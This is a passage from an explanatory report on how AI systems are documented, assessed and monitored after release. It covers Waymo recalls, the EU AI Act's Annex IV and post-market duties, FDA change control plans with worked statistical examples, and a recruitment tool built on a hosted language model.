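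Waymo has had a similar problem with closed freeway lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes a series of entries into construction zones to software that put too much weight on avoiding other hazards "and/or" did not recognise the zone. The first would be a planning fault and the second a detection fault, but the wording leaves open how much each contributed. Waymo updated the software in June and resumed freeway driving. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the robotaxis were then involved in 11 more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury. Waymo has taken all 4,488 of its vehicles off freeways while it works on another fix. A restriction like this changes the permitted operating conditions, so the environment description has to change even before the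 software does.

### What two standards ask for during operation

Two standards published since the Tempe crash deal with this kind of follow-up. UL 4600, from the American standards organisation UL, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. It calls for a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe. It also calls for safety performance indicators, which measure whether the claims in that argument still hold once the vehicle is in use.

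A safety case might claim that robotaxis illegally pass a stopped school bus at most once in 100,000 encounters. If field data show a rate of five in 100,000, the claim is false even if nobody got hurt. The developer then has to find the cause and correct the vehicle, the safety case's argument, or both.

ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, focuses on the AI components of road vehicles. It requires developers to plan how they will monitor those components in the field and keep re-evaluating the safety argument as data come in. They also have to assess the effects of a change before deploying it. For the August 2025 release, that should have meant rechecking every claim that depended on predicting other road users' behavior, including claims about school buses.

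Both standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, and both let developers choose most of their own measures and limits. The choice of measures matters because a company that tracked only collisions would have found nothing wrong with the school-bus update, but could have acted after the first illegal pass if it had tracked those too.

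## The EU AI Act: technical documentation and post-market monitoring

The EU AI Act will legally require much of what UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800 recommend for high-risk AI systems. Most of these requirements start in December 2027 or August 2028, after a delay that the EU adopted in July 2026.

An AI system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Annex I lists EU product laws, such as those on medical devices. AI covered by those laws is high-risk if it is the product itself or a safety component of it, and if the product must be assessed by a third party.

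The power-grid fault detector would probably be high-risk under Annex III, because its purpose is to prevent fires and injuries. A sepsis model sold in Europe as a medical device would probably come under Annex I. The apple sorter would come under neither. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, excludes quality control unrelated to safety.

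Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. The main evidence is the technical documentation, and Annex IV lists its minimum contents.

### Annex IV, item by item

The table sorts everything in the European Commission's *Annex IV* by the description it would belong to.

| Item | Contents | Where it belongs |
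|---|---|---|
| 1(a) | Purpose, provider, version | Environment (purpose), architecture (version) |
| 1(b) | Interaction with outside hardware, software and AI | Environment |
| 1(c) | Software and firmware versions, update requirements | Architecture |
| 1(d) | Forms of release, such as a download or an online service | Architecture |
| 1(e) | Hardware the system runs on | Architecture |
| 1(f) | Pictures of the product that contains the system | Environment |
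| 1(g) | User interface | Architecture |
| 1(h) | Instructions for use | Environment |
| 2(a) | Development steps, including use of pretrained systems | Development |
| 2(b) | Design choices, their reasons, the optimisation goal, trade-offs | Development |
| 2(c) | System architecture; computing resources for training and testing | Architecture, development |
| 2(d) | Training data: origin, selection, labelling, cleaning | Development |
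| 2(e) | Human oversight that the system needs | Environment (overseers), architecture (technical aids) |
| 2(f) | Changes planned in advance | Development or architecture, depending on the change |
| 2(g) | Validation and testing, with signed and dated reports | Development |
| 2(h) | Cybersecurity measures | Architecture |
| 3 | Capabilities, limits, accuracy for particular groups, foreseeable risks, oversight, input data | All three |
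| 4 | Why the performance measures are suitable | Development |
| 5 | Risk management system | All three |
| 6 | Changes over the life cycle | Development or architecture, depending on the change |
| 7 | Standards applied | None (legal formality) |
| 8 | Declaration of conformity | None (legal formality) |
| 9 | System for evaluating performance after release | Monitoring plan |

Some of this sorting is debatable. Schnitzer's group counts only software as the AI system, for example, so an EAM diagram would show the hardware as part of the environment.

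Item 2(b) is the most useful for a development record. It covers "the key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made", so the fault detector's provider would have to explain why it chose a deep neural network that operators can't follow. It also covers "what the system is designed to optimise for", so Optum would have had to record that its model's target was cost.

Item 2(c) covers "how software components build on or feed into each other", which is roughly what an EAM Architecture Diagram shows. It also covers the computing resources used in training, which are not part of how the finished system runs.

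Annex IV has no separate item for timing or fallbacks. A provider could describe every component of a system like Uber's and leave out the one-second braking delay, unless it recognised the delay as a source of risk under item 3. The annex doesn't mention random seeds or rejected training runs either. The annex sets only a minimum, so an assessor should ask for these details.

### One file, kept up to date

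All of this goes into one file, along with the monitoring plan. The provider must complete the file before release and keep it up to date, according to Springlex's *Article 11 Technical documentation*. For AI in a product such as a medical device, the file must also contain whatever the product law requires, according to a copy of the article from DATUREX, a German data-protection firm.

A provider can still keep separate descriptions, because one file can contain several documents, each with its own owner and version number. If the fault detector's developers retrain it for a new region, they need to add new test reports and a description of the new data, but the instructions for use may stay the same.

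Because providers must keep the file up to date, they might overwrite old entries. Annex IV partly guards against this by requiring dated, signed test reports and, in item 6, a description of relevant changes. Keeping an unchanged copy of the file for each released version, as Lucaj and colleagues prefer, would be safer.

A single file also means that one company has to answer for facts that other companies hold. The 2026 amendments strengthen that company's position. Anyone who supplies a model or component for a high-risk system must agree in writing what information, technical access and help the provider will get. (Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model.)

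A company that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system becomes its provider. The original provider must then hand over enough documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. Breaking these rules can lead to a fine. But an original provider can avoid the duty to help by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

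Smaller firms may supply the Annex IV information on a simplified form, which the European Commission has to produce. The amendments extend this option from small and medium-sized enterprises to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown that category. The Commission estimated that including them would make compliance easier for another 8,250 companies. However, a company's size is a poor guide to the harm its product can do. A firm of 30 people could sell a sepsis model to a hundred hospitals, so the simplified form would need to collect the same facts about the training target as the full documentation.

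### How information moves between phases

Five articles are meant to keep the file connected to what happens in use.

| Article | What the provider does | Where the information goes |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Identifies and estimates risks, and chooses remedies | Into the design and the file |
| 11 | Documents the system and the evidence for it | To assessors and authorities |
| 12 | Builds in automatic logs | To deployers and into monitoring |
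| 72 | Collects and analyses data from use | Back into risk management |
| 73 | Reports and investigates serious incidents | To authorities, then into corrections |

Article 9 links monitoring back to development. According to *Article 9*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text, risk management includes evaluating risks that appear in monitoring data after release. The European Commission's *Recital 155* describes the aim as letting providers use their experience after release to improve their systems and development process.

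Suppose the fault detector misses a live wire lying on dry soil, and a farmer who touches it dies. The grid company finds out on 1 March and tells the provider the same day. The European Commission's *Article 73* requires the provider to report the death as soon as it suspects that the detector contributed, and by 11 March at the latest. The limit is 15 days for most other serious incidents and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. If the provider doesn't yet have all the facts, it can send an incomplete report first.

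The provider then has to investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem. Before telling the authorities, it must not alter the detector in any way that could affect a later search for the cause. The sensible approach is to preserve the original and experiment on a copy.

If the logs show that the electrical signals changed after the grid company replaced some overhead lines with underground cable, the provider adds this risk to its risk management system, retrains the detector and updates the file. It adds the new data and test results to the development record, a tighter drift alarm to the architecture description, and the underground cable to the environment description.

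Incident reports can also help people who use other systems. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reporting duty partly as an early warning system, which should help authorities notice harmful patterns. For example, similar reports of missed wires from three countries would suggest a fault in the detector, while a single report might look like bad luck.

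The weak point is the supply of data from use. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* requires logs that help to identify risks and support monitoring. But a detector that misses a fault raises no alarm, so its log may look the same as on an uneventful day. The provider learns of the miss only if somebody compares the log with faults that repair crews found by other means. The European Commission's *Article 72* covers data that deployers "may" provide and data from other sources. A good monitoring plan would therefore include an agreement that the grid company will send the provider details of every fault its crews find.

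### When a change needs a new assessment

A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Under the definition in Springlex's *Article 12 Record-keeping*, a change after release is substantial if

- the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original assessment, and
- it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

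For the fault detector, this would probably work out as follows.

| Change after release | New assessment? |
|---|---|
| Quarterly retraining within limits set in the original file | No |
| Unplanned switch from a neural network to decision trees | Yes, if it affects compliance, for instance on accuracy |
| Detector cuts the power itself, where a person used to decide | Yes, because it affects human oversight and probably the purpose |
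| New colours on the dashboard | No, unless they make alarms harder to read |
| Wetter winters change the signals but the software stays the same | No, because nobody has changed the system |

The last row leaves a large gap, because drift can make a detector much less accurate without triggering a new assessment. The Act relies on monitoring and risk management to deal with drift. Retraining the detector to correct for it could also require a new assessment, unless the provider had planned for the retraining.

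Item 2(f) of Annex IV covers planned changes. The European Commission's *Article 43* exempts planned changes to systems that continue to learn after release if the original file describes them. That description has to include the effect on performance and the technical means of keeping the system compliant. For the fault detector, it could name the type of network and the source of new data, and require each new version to find at least 95 of 100 test faults. If a version failed, the old one would stay in use. This plan would also be a good start on the missing EAM diagram for continued learning.

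The Act is less clear about how likely an effect on compliance has to be. It defines a substantial change as one that affects compliance, but the European Commission's *Recital 128* includes any change that "may affect" it, such as a new operating system or software architecture. Recitals help courts interpret a law but can't override its articles. A cautious provider would follow the recital, but one in a hurry could rely on the definition and proceed if its own tests showed no effect.

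In most Annex III cases, nobody outside the company would check that decision in advance. Except for biometric systems such as facial recognition, Annex III systems go through "internal control", in which the provider does the conformity assessment itself. The same company therefore decides whether a change is substantial and whether the changed system passes. An authority may examine the file later, perhaps after an accident.

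Small changes can also add up, as they probably did in OpenAI's GPT-4o update. A provider should therefore compare each new version with the assessed version as well as the previous one. Otherwise, a series of updates that each seem harmless could produce a system that nobody has assessed.

### What the 87 requirements cover

In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (September 2026), Schnitzer and colleagues measured how much of the Act deals directly with the risks of AI. They split Articles 8 to 15 into 111 statements, following the Act's own articles, paragraphs and points, and used the words "shall", "must" and "may" to divide any block of text that contained several obligations. They then removed 24 statements that imposed no duty on a company, such as permissions and instructions to the Commission, which left 87 requirements.

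Four raters sorted these into requirements that address a specific AI risk, requirements to run a process, and requirements to produce documentation.

| Article | AI risk | Process | Documentation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | 0 | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| 10, data | 11 | 7 | 1 | 19 |
| 11, technical documentation | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 12, logs | 0 | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| 13, information for deployers | 2 | 0 | 14 | 16 |
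| 14, human oversight | 8 | 4 | 0 | 12 |
| 15, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | 6 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Total | 27 | 40 | 20 | 87 |

Only 31 per cent of the requirements address an AI risk directly, but the other 69 per cent are more than paperwork. All 18 requirements in Article 9 count as process, yet together they oblige a provider to look for every known and reasonably foreseeable risk, including risks that the Act never names. The percentages also depend on how finely the legislators divided the text, a weakness they share with the counts from the list of 24 hazards.

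Each rater gave a confidence level with every answer, and the category with the highest score won:

score of category c = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + w₄r₄

r is 1 if a rater chose category c and 0 if not, and w is 0.33, 0.66 or 1 for low, medium or high confidence. One high-confidence vote outweighs three low-confidence votes, which add up to only 0.99.

The raters agreed fairly well, with an overall kappa of 0.69, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was lowest for the AI-risk category, at 0.61, and for one pair of raters it fell to 0.46. All four raters were AI specialists at the same institution, so they may share blind spots, and a lawyer might have sorted the requirements differently. They had also practised on 21 of the 87 requirements, revising the instructions until they agreed, which probably raised the final kappa a little.

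The researchers derived 40 sources of risk from the raters' notes. Seventeen concern data, 13 concern the interaction between people and the system, and 10 are technical, such as lack of robustness and data poisoning. Three of the data risks involve leaks or misuse of sensitive personal data. They came from a paragraph of Article 10 that the July 2026 amendments deleted, although its safeguards survive in a new Article 4a. The study describes the law as of May 2026, so repeating it under the amended law would give slightly different totals.

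The most serious omission is distribution shift, which none of the 27 AI-risk requirements explicitly addresses. The older list of 24 hazards has three entries for it. The requirement for representative data helps at the time of release but not when conditions change later. Article 72, which the study didn't cover, could fill much of this gap because it requires monitoring throughout a system's lifetime. But it doesn't name drift either, so a provider could treat counting complaints as monitoring and never compare recent inputs with the training data. The fault detector's monitoring plan should therefore include its drift check.

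### When the duties start

Many papers, including the study of 87 requirements, give outdated starting dates. The dates given here are from the amended Act.

| Rule | Date |
|---|---|
| High-risk requirements for Annex III uses | 2 December 2027 (was 2 August 2026) |
| High-risk requirements for Annex I products | 2 August 2028 (was 2 August 2027) |
| Commission guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template | Due by 2 September 2027 |
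| Compliance of older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

The amendments postponed Articles 9, 11 and 12, among other rules. They did not postpone the parts of the Act that contain Articles 43, 72 and 73, so those articles formally began to apply on 2 August 2026. Digital Policy Alert's policy tracker page, *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, lists the duties to monitor systems and report incidents as in force from that day.

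In practice, these duties don't yet bind anyone. Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is also among the postponed rules. In a presentation included in the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus VII* (2025), the Commission explained that no system counts as high-risk until Article 6 applies, so related duties elsewhere in the Act have no practical effect. The presentation described the proposal, but the final law postpones the same sections, so the reasoning still applies. Article 72 would also be hard to follow on its own, since it requires providers to monitor compliance with requirements that don't yet apply and to include their monitoring plan in technical documentation they don't yet have to keep.

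If the fault detector missed a live wire in December 2026, its provider would therefore not have to report any resulting accident under Article 73, though other laws could still require a report.

The amendments moved machinery to a part of Annex I where most of the Act doesn't apply directly. The Commission must instead add matching AI requirements to the EU's machinery regulation, including requirements on monitoring and incident reports. The requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

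### Was the delay justified?

The European Parliament and Council officially attribute the delay to missing standards and guidance that companies need, and to national authorities that were not yet in place. They argue that keeping the original dates would have raised costs too much.

Harmonised standards matter because the Act's requirements are broad. Article 15, for example, requires an appropriate level of accuracy but gives no number or way to measure it. The standards are meant to supply such details. If a provider follows one, authorities presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers, which is called a "presumption of conformity". Without standards, Annex IV requires the provider to describe its own solutions in detail, and two careful companies could choose different solutions.

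The missing standards are a more immediate problem for providers of biometric systems, who can't use internal control without harmonised standards or official substitutes. They must instead go to a notified body, an independent organisation authorised to carry out assessments. The European Commission reported in its 2025 proposal that the designation of these bodies was also late. Under the original deadlines, some companies could have needed an assessment before any body was authorised to carry it out.

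That is a good argument for delaying some of the rules, but a weaker one for delaying the documentation. According to the Commission's presentation, harmonised standards are voluntary and providers can comply without them. A company doesn't need a standard to write down what its model predicts, why it chose that target and how its components fit together. The EU could have started those parts of Article 11 on time and postponed the requirements that depend on agreed measurements. The file wouldn't yet have demonstrated full compliance, but investigators could have consulted it after an accident.

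The delay also lets more systems avoid the new rules. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start is exempt until its design changes significantly, unless it is intended for public authorities. The exemption covers the type and model, not just the units already sold. If one fault detector goes into service in November 2027, the provider can keep selling identical ones for years without an Annex IV file. The delay gave companies another 12 to 16 months to put a first unit on the market.

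The exemption gives companies a reason to keep an old design even when a new one would be safer. The exemption matters less for software that developers redesign often, since a significant design change brings the system under the Act. But the amendments don't specify whether retraining a model on new data counts as a design change. The Commission should clarify this before December 2027, because otherwise a provider could retrain an exempt detector every month and argue that its design hadn't changed.

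Under the original proposal, the Commission could have started the rules early once it confirmed that enough standards and guidance were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. The final law fixes those dates. Companies can plan around them more easily, but the rules can't start sooner even if the standards are ready early.

The standards seem unlikely to arrive early. The Commission requested them in decisions dated 2023 and 2025, and in May 2026 Schnitzer and colleagues described them as unfinished and at risk of further delay. The Commission says it will publish temporary guidelines for the areas with the longest delays well before December 2027. The amendments also require it to request standards that would help companies comply with the AI Act and product laws together, which adds to the work.

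Monitoring plans will be even less standardised than the original Act intended. The Commission had to adopt a binding template, but the amendments replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template. The official argument is that providers need to fit monitoring to their own organisations, which is reasonable because a useful plan for a fault detector has little in common with one for a hiring tool. Still, a few compulsory entries, such as how the provider will find missed cases and check for drift, would have suited both. The voluntary template is due only three months before the first high-risk rules apply, so careful providers will have to write their plans without it.

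## Medical devices in the United States: changes planned before release

A development record is hardest to keep separate from an architecture description when developers keep retraining a model after release, because its development never really ends. EU law exempts some planned changes from a new assessment but gives little detail on how to plan them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, gives much more detail. It lets a maker set out future changes in a predetermined change control plan, which it reviews together with the device.

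A maker generally needs a new authorisation for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Under a law from December 2022, it doesn't need one for changes that follow an authorised plan. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes the three parts a plan should contain, and the current version (2025) keeps them. The guidance isn't binding, but a maker that departs from its authorised plan risks legal action, including seizure of the device.

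Healthcare Dive reports that the FDA has authorised plans through all three of its main routes to market: 510(k) for devices similar to one already on sale, De Novo for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk, and premarket approval for the riskiest devices.

### The three parts of a plan

The description of modifications lists each change the maker plans and the reason for it. The FDA recommends limiting the list to a small number of specific changes that the maker can test. The description also covers how often updates will happen, whether software will make them automatically, and whether every device will get the same update. All the changes have to stay within the device's intended use.

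The modification protocol explains how the maker will carry out each change. It has four components:

- data management, including how the maker will collect and label new data
- retraining, including what triggers it and which parts of the software may change
- performance evaluation, with the tests and pass marks
- update procedures, including how the maker will inform users and monitor the device afterwards

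The retraining component is close to a development record written in advance. The FDA lists the loss function, the optimisation method and the hyperparameters among its examples of parts that may change, and it asks for the reason behind each change.

The impact assessment compares the device after each change with the original and explains how the planned tests will control the risks. It also covers the combined effect of all the changes, and checking that effect could have exposed the apple plant's double correction.

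### An X-ray reader and two new machines

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes and moves the likely cases up the radiologist's queue. The maker designed it for specific X-ray machines. The maker's plan allows retraining the software on new images so that it finds more misplaced tubes, and extending it to additional machines. The FDA uses letters in place of numbers, so the figures below are invented.

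Suppose the original device finds 85 per cent of misplaced tubes. The maker retrains it on images that include some from two new machines, then tests it on 500 images of misplaced tubes from the current machines, 500 from the new ones, and 2,000 images of correctly placed tubes.

| Pass mark in the plan | Result | Passed? |
|---|---|---|
| Finds at least 90% of misplaced tubes on current machines, with the whole 95% confidence interval above 85% | 455 of 500, or 91% (88.5 to 93.5%) | Yes |
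| Raises no alarm for at least 85% of correctly placed tubes | 1,740 of 2,000, or 87% | Yes |
| Sensitivity on new machines differs by less than 5 points, including the whole confidence interval | 450 of 500, or 90%, a difference of −1 point (−4.6 to +2.6) | Yes |

A confidence interval is the range of true values reasonably consistent with a test result. For the difference between two groups of machines, it is roughly

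(p₂ − p₁) ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

where p is the share of misplaced tubes the device found and n is the number tested. With 500 tubes in each group, the second term is 3.6 points. With only 100 in each, the same percentages would give 8.1 points and the device would fail. So the maker can't pass by running a test too small to reveal a problem.

The FDA expects the developers to have no access to the test images during retraining. These images should generally come from several hospitals other than those that supplied the training images, and the patients should resemble those on whom doctors will use the device. (The FDA calls the validation set "tuning data".)

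The plan must also specify how the maker decides the right answer for each image, for instance by a majority vote of three radiologists. If the maker later relies on one radiologist, it has departed from the plan, even if the new version passes every test. In the FDA's example of ventilator software, a similar departure requires a new submission.

If the retrained device fails the test, the maker must record the failure and leave that change out, so hospitals keep the current version. The maker may repeat the test if an investigation shows that the cause was unrelated to the plan, such as corrupted files.

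It could also retrain the device again and test the new version, but repeated attempts make a lucky pass more likely. If a worthless version has a 5 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one of ten passes is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%

This assumes that each attempt has an independent chance of passing. The FDA also asks makers how they will keep repeated use of the same test images from biasing the results. Failed attempts belong in the development record, like any other rejected runs.

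Some useful changes remain outside the plan. In the FDA's example, the maker also trains the software to recognise a collapsed lung in the same images, and the software does so just as accurately. The maker still needs a new authorisation because the plan covered only feeding tubes.

### What each retraining adds to the records

For the X-ray reader, the update would affect all three descriptions.

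| Document | What the maker adds or changes |
|---|---|
| Development record | New images and labels, changed settings and reasons, test results, failed attempts |
| Architecture description | Model version, any new image preparation, the earlier version that engineers can restore |
| Environment description | The two new X-ray machines and the hospitals that use them |

If retraining changes only the model's parameters, the architecture description may need just a new version number. Development continues across versions, but each version's training ends before its release, so the record of that version can then stay fixed.

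The FDA recommends comparing each new version with the original device as well as the previous version. Suppose a plan lets specificity fall by up to 3 points, and each of four updates lowers it by 2.5. Every update would pass a comparison with the version before it, even though specificity would fall by 10 points in total. The second update would fail a comparison with the original, because the total loss would already be 5 points.

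Under US law, a competitor that wants to sell a similar device through the 510(k) route must compare it with the version the FDA reviewed, without any changes made later under the plan. The competitor can use the changed version only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

Automatic updates are harder to control. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* describes the concern that a continuously learning algorithm could diverge from the version the FDA reviewed. The FDA is willing to consider plans for automatic updates and suggests that makers limit how much these updates can change the algorithm.

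If a device retrains every night, its software should save the data, settings and test results each time, and keep the old version if the new one fails. If a device learns separately at each hospital, every hospital needs its own development record, as with the locally trained versions of the Epic Sepsis Model. A device that changed after every patient would leave no time for a proper test between versions, so its development could not be separated from its operation and its use would not be justified.

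### A real update to a lung-scan reader

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update that followed an authorised plan. The device, Fibresolve, analyses CT scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 adds a second neural network that also takes in the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath). When these data are missing, the system uses version 1.

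The development record therefore gains a new model, although its developers trained it on the same group of patients as version 1. The architecture description gains a component, three inputs and a rule for when to use the fallback.

Version 2 had to meet the minimum standards for version 1, a sensitivity above 30 per cent and a specificity above 80 per cent. Neither figure could be more than 10 percentage points lower than version 1's. The researchers ran both versions on 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease.

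| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Version 2 passed. It found three more patients with the disease than version 1 and raised three fewer false alarms, but these gains are small enough to be due to chance. Both versions did better on the 137 thin-slice scans, the kind the device is meant for, where sensitivity was 55.0 per cent for version 1 and 57.5 per cent for version 2.

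The 10-point margin is harder to defend. The researchers based it on the lower end of version 1's confidence interval, which for sensitivity was 31 per cent, 10 points below the measured value. This method makes the test more lenient when the original evidence is weaker. With four times as many patients, the interval would have been about half as wide, and the same method would have allowed a loss of only about 5 points. It would make more sense to base the margin on how many extra missed patients doctors would accept.

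The fallback can also make the two versions look more alike than they are. Twenty-nine of the 300 patients had no lung capacity measurement, so both versions used the fallback and gave the same answer for each of them. That made little difference here. But if half the patients had used the fallback, version 2 could have lost 16 points of sensitivity among the rest and appeared only 8 points worse overall. A plan for a device with a fallback should set a separate pass mark for the patients who get the new component.

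Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge that they reused the patients from the original study, so their results aren't new independent evidence. At least one of them is affiliated with IMVARIA, which makes the device. Still, reusing the patients let them compare the two versions directly, and the paper gives far more detail about an update than hospitals usually get.

### How many devices have plans, and what the public can see

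Plans were still uncommon in 2024. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that 28 of the 168 AI devices the FDA authorised that year, or 16.7 per cent, had one. Fifteen of the 28 were radiology devices. The FDA didn't finish its guidance until December 2024, so the share may well have risen since. PR Urgent's *New FDA Data Requirements for AI-Enabled SaMD* (2026), a vendor's press release, puts the total number of AI devices authorised by the end of 2025 at 1,451, including a record 295 that year.

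The same study of devices from 2024 found that only 73 of the 168 public summaries reported patients' sex, and 26 reported race or ethnicity. A maker may have given the FDA more information than it published, but a hospital reading the summary often can't tell whether the test patients resembled its own.

For devices with a plan, the FDA recommends that public documents summarise the planned changes, the tests, the performance requirements and how users will hear about updates. Makers can leave out trade secrets. The FDA also recommends updating the labelling to show the device's current performance and the data behind each change. The labelling advice is more useful for hospitals, because a summary from the original authorisation describes a version they may no longer be using.

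Thin summaries also make it harder to learn from recalls. To find out whether weak testing before release leads to more recalls, researchers would need to know how the maker tested each device and which version it recalled. They would also have to account for how widely hospitals use each device, since a fault in a popular one is more likely to be found. A public version history, with test results for each version, would make such a study much easier.

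### The unfinished life cycle guidance

A change control plan covers only the changes a maker foresees. In January 2025 the FDA published broader draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, from design to maintenance. In *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*, Al-Faruque (2025) reports that the draft is 67 pages long and includes examples of how to document a device for the FDA. According to *From Bench to Bedside*, its recommendations cover risk assessment, data management and validation before release, and plans for detecting data drift afterwards.

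The Federal Register (2025) notice stated that the draft was not yet for implementation, and progress since then has been slow. For the 2026 fiscal year, the FDA put the final version on its B-list, which *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026 (FY2026)* defines as guidance to publish "as resources permit". *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the FDA made it a top priority in October 2026 and aimed to finish it within 12 months.

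The FDA is also considering how to regulate devices that use generative AI, which produces text or images. In a discussion paper issued in August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for views on risk assessment, evaluation before release and monitoring afterwards. RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments, with widely differing advice. The discussion paper is an early step and doesn't require makers to monitor anything.

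### Is monitoring after release strong enough?

The main criticism is that the FDA examines a device closely before release but leaves much of the later monitoring to its maker. The guidance on change control plans partly supports this. The FDA expects makers to monitor safety and effectiveness as they release updates, but says their plans "may include" real-world monitoring. It also asks makers without a risk-based plan for monitoring performance to explain why they don't need one, which implies that some may not.

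The law lets the FDA require a change control plan to include performance requirements and a duty to notify if the device doesn't work as intended. The FDA also asks device makers how they will detect worse performance in particular patient groups, and whether they have criteria for restoring an earlier version. These are good questions, but their effect depends on which answers the FDA accepts.

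Device makers and doctors tend to stress the delays caused by slow approval. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues argue that change plans get improvements to patients sooner, while continuous monitoring for drift guards against harm, but their paper reports no monitoring results from hospitals. A surgeons' society makes a similar case in *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, warning that without such plans, repeated reviews could delay useful improvements. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that a framework badly calibrated in either direction could delay patients' access to useful tools.

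These are good arguments for letting makers update devices without a new review each time. They don't justify weak monitoring, since monitoring matters more when fewer changes are reviewed.

Monitoring the X-ray reader needn't be difficult, because radiologists read every image anyway and can report the misplaced tubes that the software missed. But one hospital may have too few cases to tell whether the device has got worse. If it sees 50 misplaced tubes a month and the device normally finds 90 per cent, the monthly detection rate will often differ from that by 4 points or more through chance alone. Twenty such hospitals would together have 1,000 cases a month, enough to detect a fall of even 5 points.

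The maker should therefore combine results from all hospitals, but also track each hospital over a longer period, since a good average can hide a failure at one site. Both require hospitals to send back the radiologists' findings along with the software's output. The change control plan should state who collects these results, how often, and how far performance must fall before the maker restores the previous version.

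## A recruitment tool built on another company's language model

A medical device maker that follows a change control plan retrains its own model, so it can keep the development record itself. But many companies sell products built on a model they did not train and can't retrain. Suppose a firm of 25 people sells a tool that helps employers choose which job applicants to interview. The tool uses a hosted language model, which runs on the model provider's computers and is reached over the internet.

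The tool works in five steps:

1. A program extracts the text of each CV and deletes the applicant's name, photograph and date of birth.
2. A search program retrieves the employer's criteria for the job.
3. The firm's prompt asks the model to score the CV from 0 to 100 against those criteria and to give reasons.
4. A filter blocks any answer that mentions age, health or family.
5. Applicants who score at least 70 go to a recruiter, who decides whom to interview.

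The firm can put all of this in an architecture description. But recruitment is a high-risk use under the EU AI Act, and the firm, as the tool's provider, will have to show that the whole system, including the model, complies.

### What the firm can find out for itself

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* examines this kind of tool. The researchers worked with developers and compliance staff at a bank to turn Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV of the Act into 94 checklist items and 488 questions. One question covers the system's objective and whether the firm can see the whole computation, including the parts that other companies supply. The study includes a simplified example but no trial with users, so it doesn't show whether asking these questions makes the tool safer.

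For the firm's development record, the answers would look roughly like this.

| Part of the development record | What the firm can do |
|---|---|
| Why it chose this model over others | Fill it in |
| How it developed the prompt, including rejected versions | Fill it in |
| Its test CVs, performance measures and results | Fill it in |
| The model's general design, size and maximum input | Copy it from the model provider |
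| Type and origin of the training data | Copy an outline from the model provider |
| Unequal scores for different groups | Test for them |
| Sensitivity to wording, layout or language | Test for it |
| Individual training examples and their labels | Leave blank |
| Loss function and reward signals | Leave blank |
| Optimiser, hyperparameters, seeds and rejected training runs | Leave blank |
| The model provider's reasons for its design choices | Leave blank |

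Tests can partly make up for the missing information. In an ablation test, the firm removes one item from a CV and scores it again. If a CV scores 74 with the name of a famous university and 66 without it, the name adds eight points, enough to put the applicant over the cut-off. The model's written reasons might still include only "strong analytical experience". Article 86 of the Act gives applicants a right to an explanation of the main elements of a decision, and the ablation result is better evidence for that explanation than the model's written reasons.

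Periodic benchmark tests and tests for whether results get worse after a model changes need only the model's answers, which a hosted model also provides. The study is too pessimistic in listing both as evidence specific to open models, whose parameters anyone can download. Methods that trace a score through the model's internal calculations do need the parameters.

Comparing scores by ethnicity may require sensitive data about real applicants. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the July 2026 amendments widened the legal basis for using personal data to detect some kinds of bias. The firm that built the tool can avoid much of the need for real applicants' data by testing the tool on invented CVs that differ in one detail.

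The remaining blanks need labels, which the EAM method doesn't provide. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) handle this well in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with limited human involvement). They write "None found" where they found no public information, "None" where they confirmed that something doesn't exist, and "Not applicable" where the question is irrelevant. The firm could use the same labels and add "refused", with the date it asked.

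### What the model provider must record and pass on

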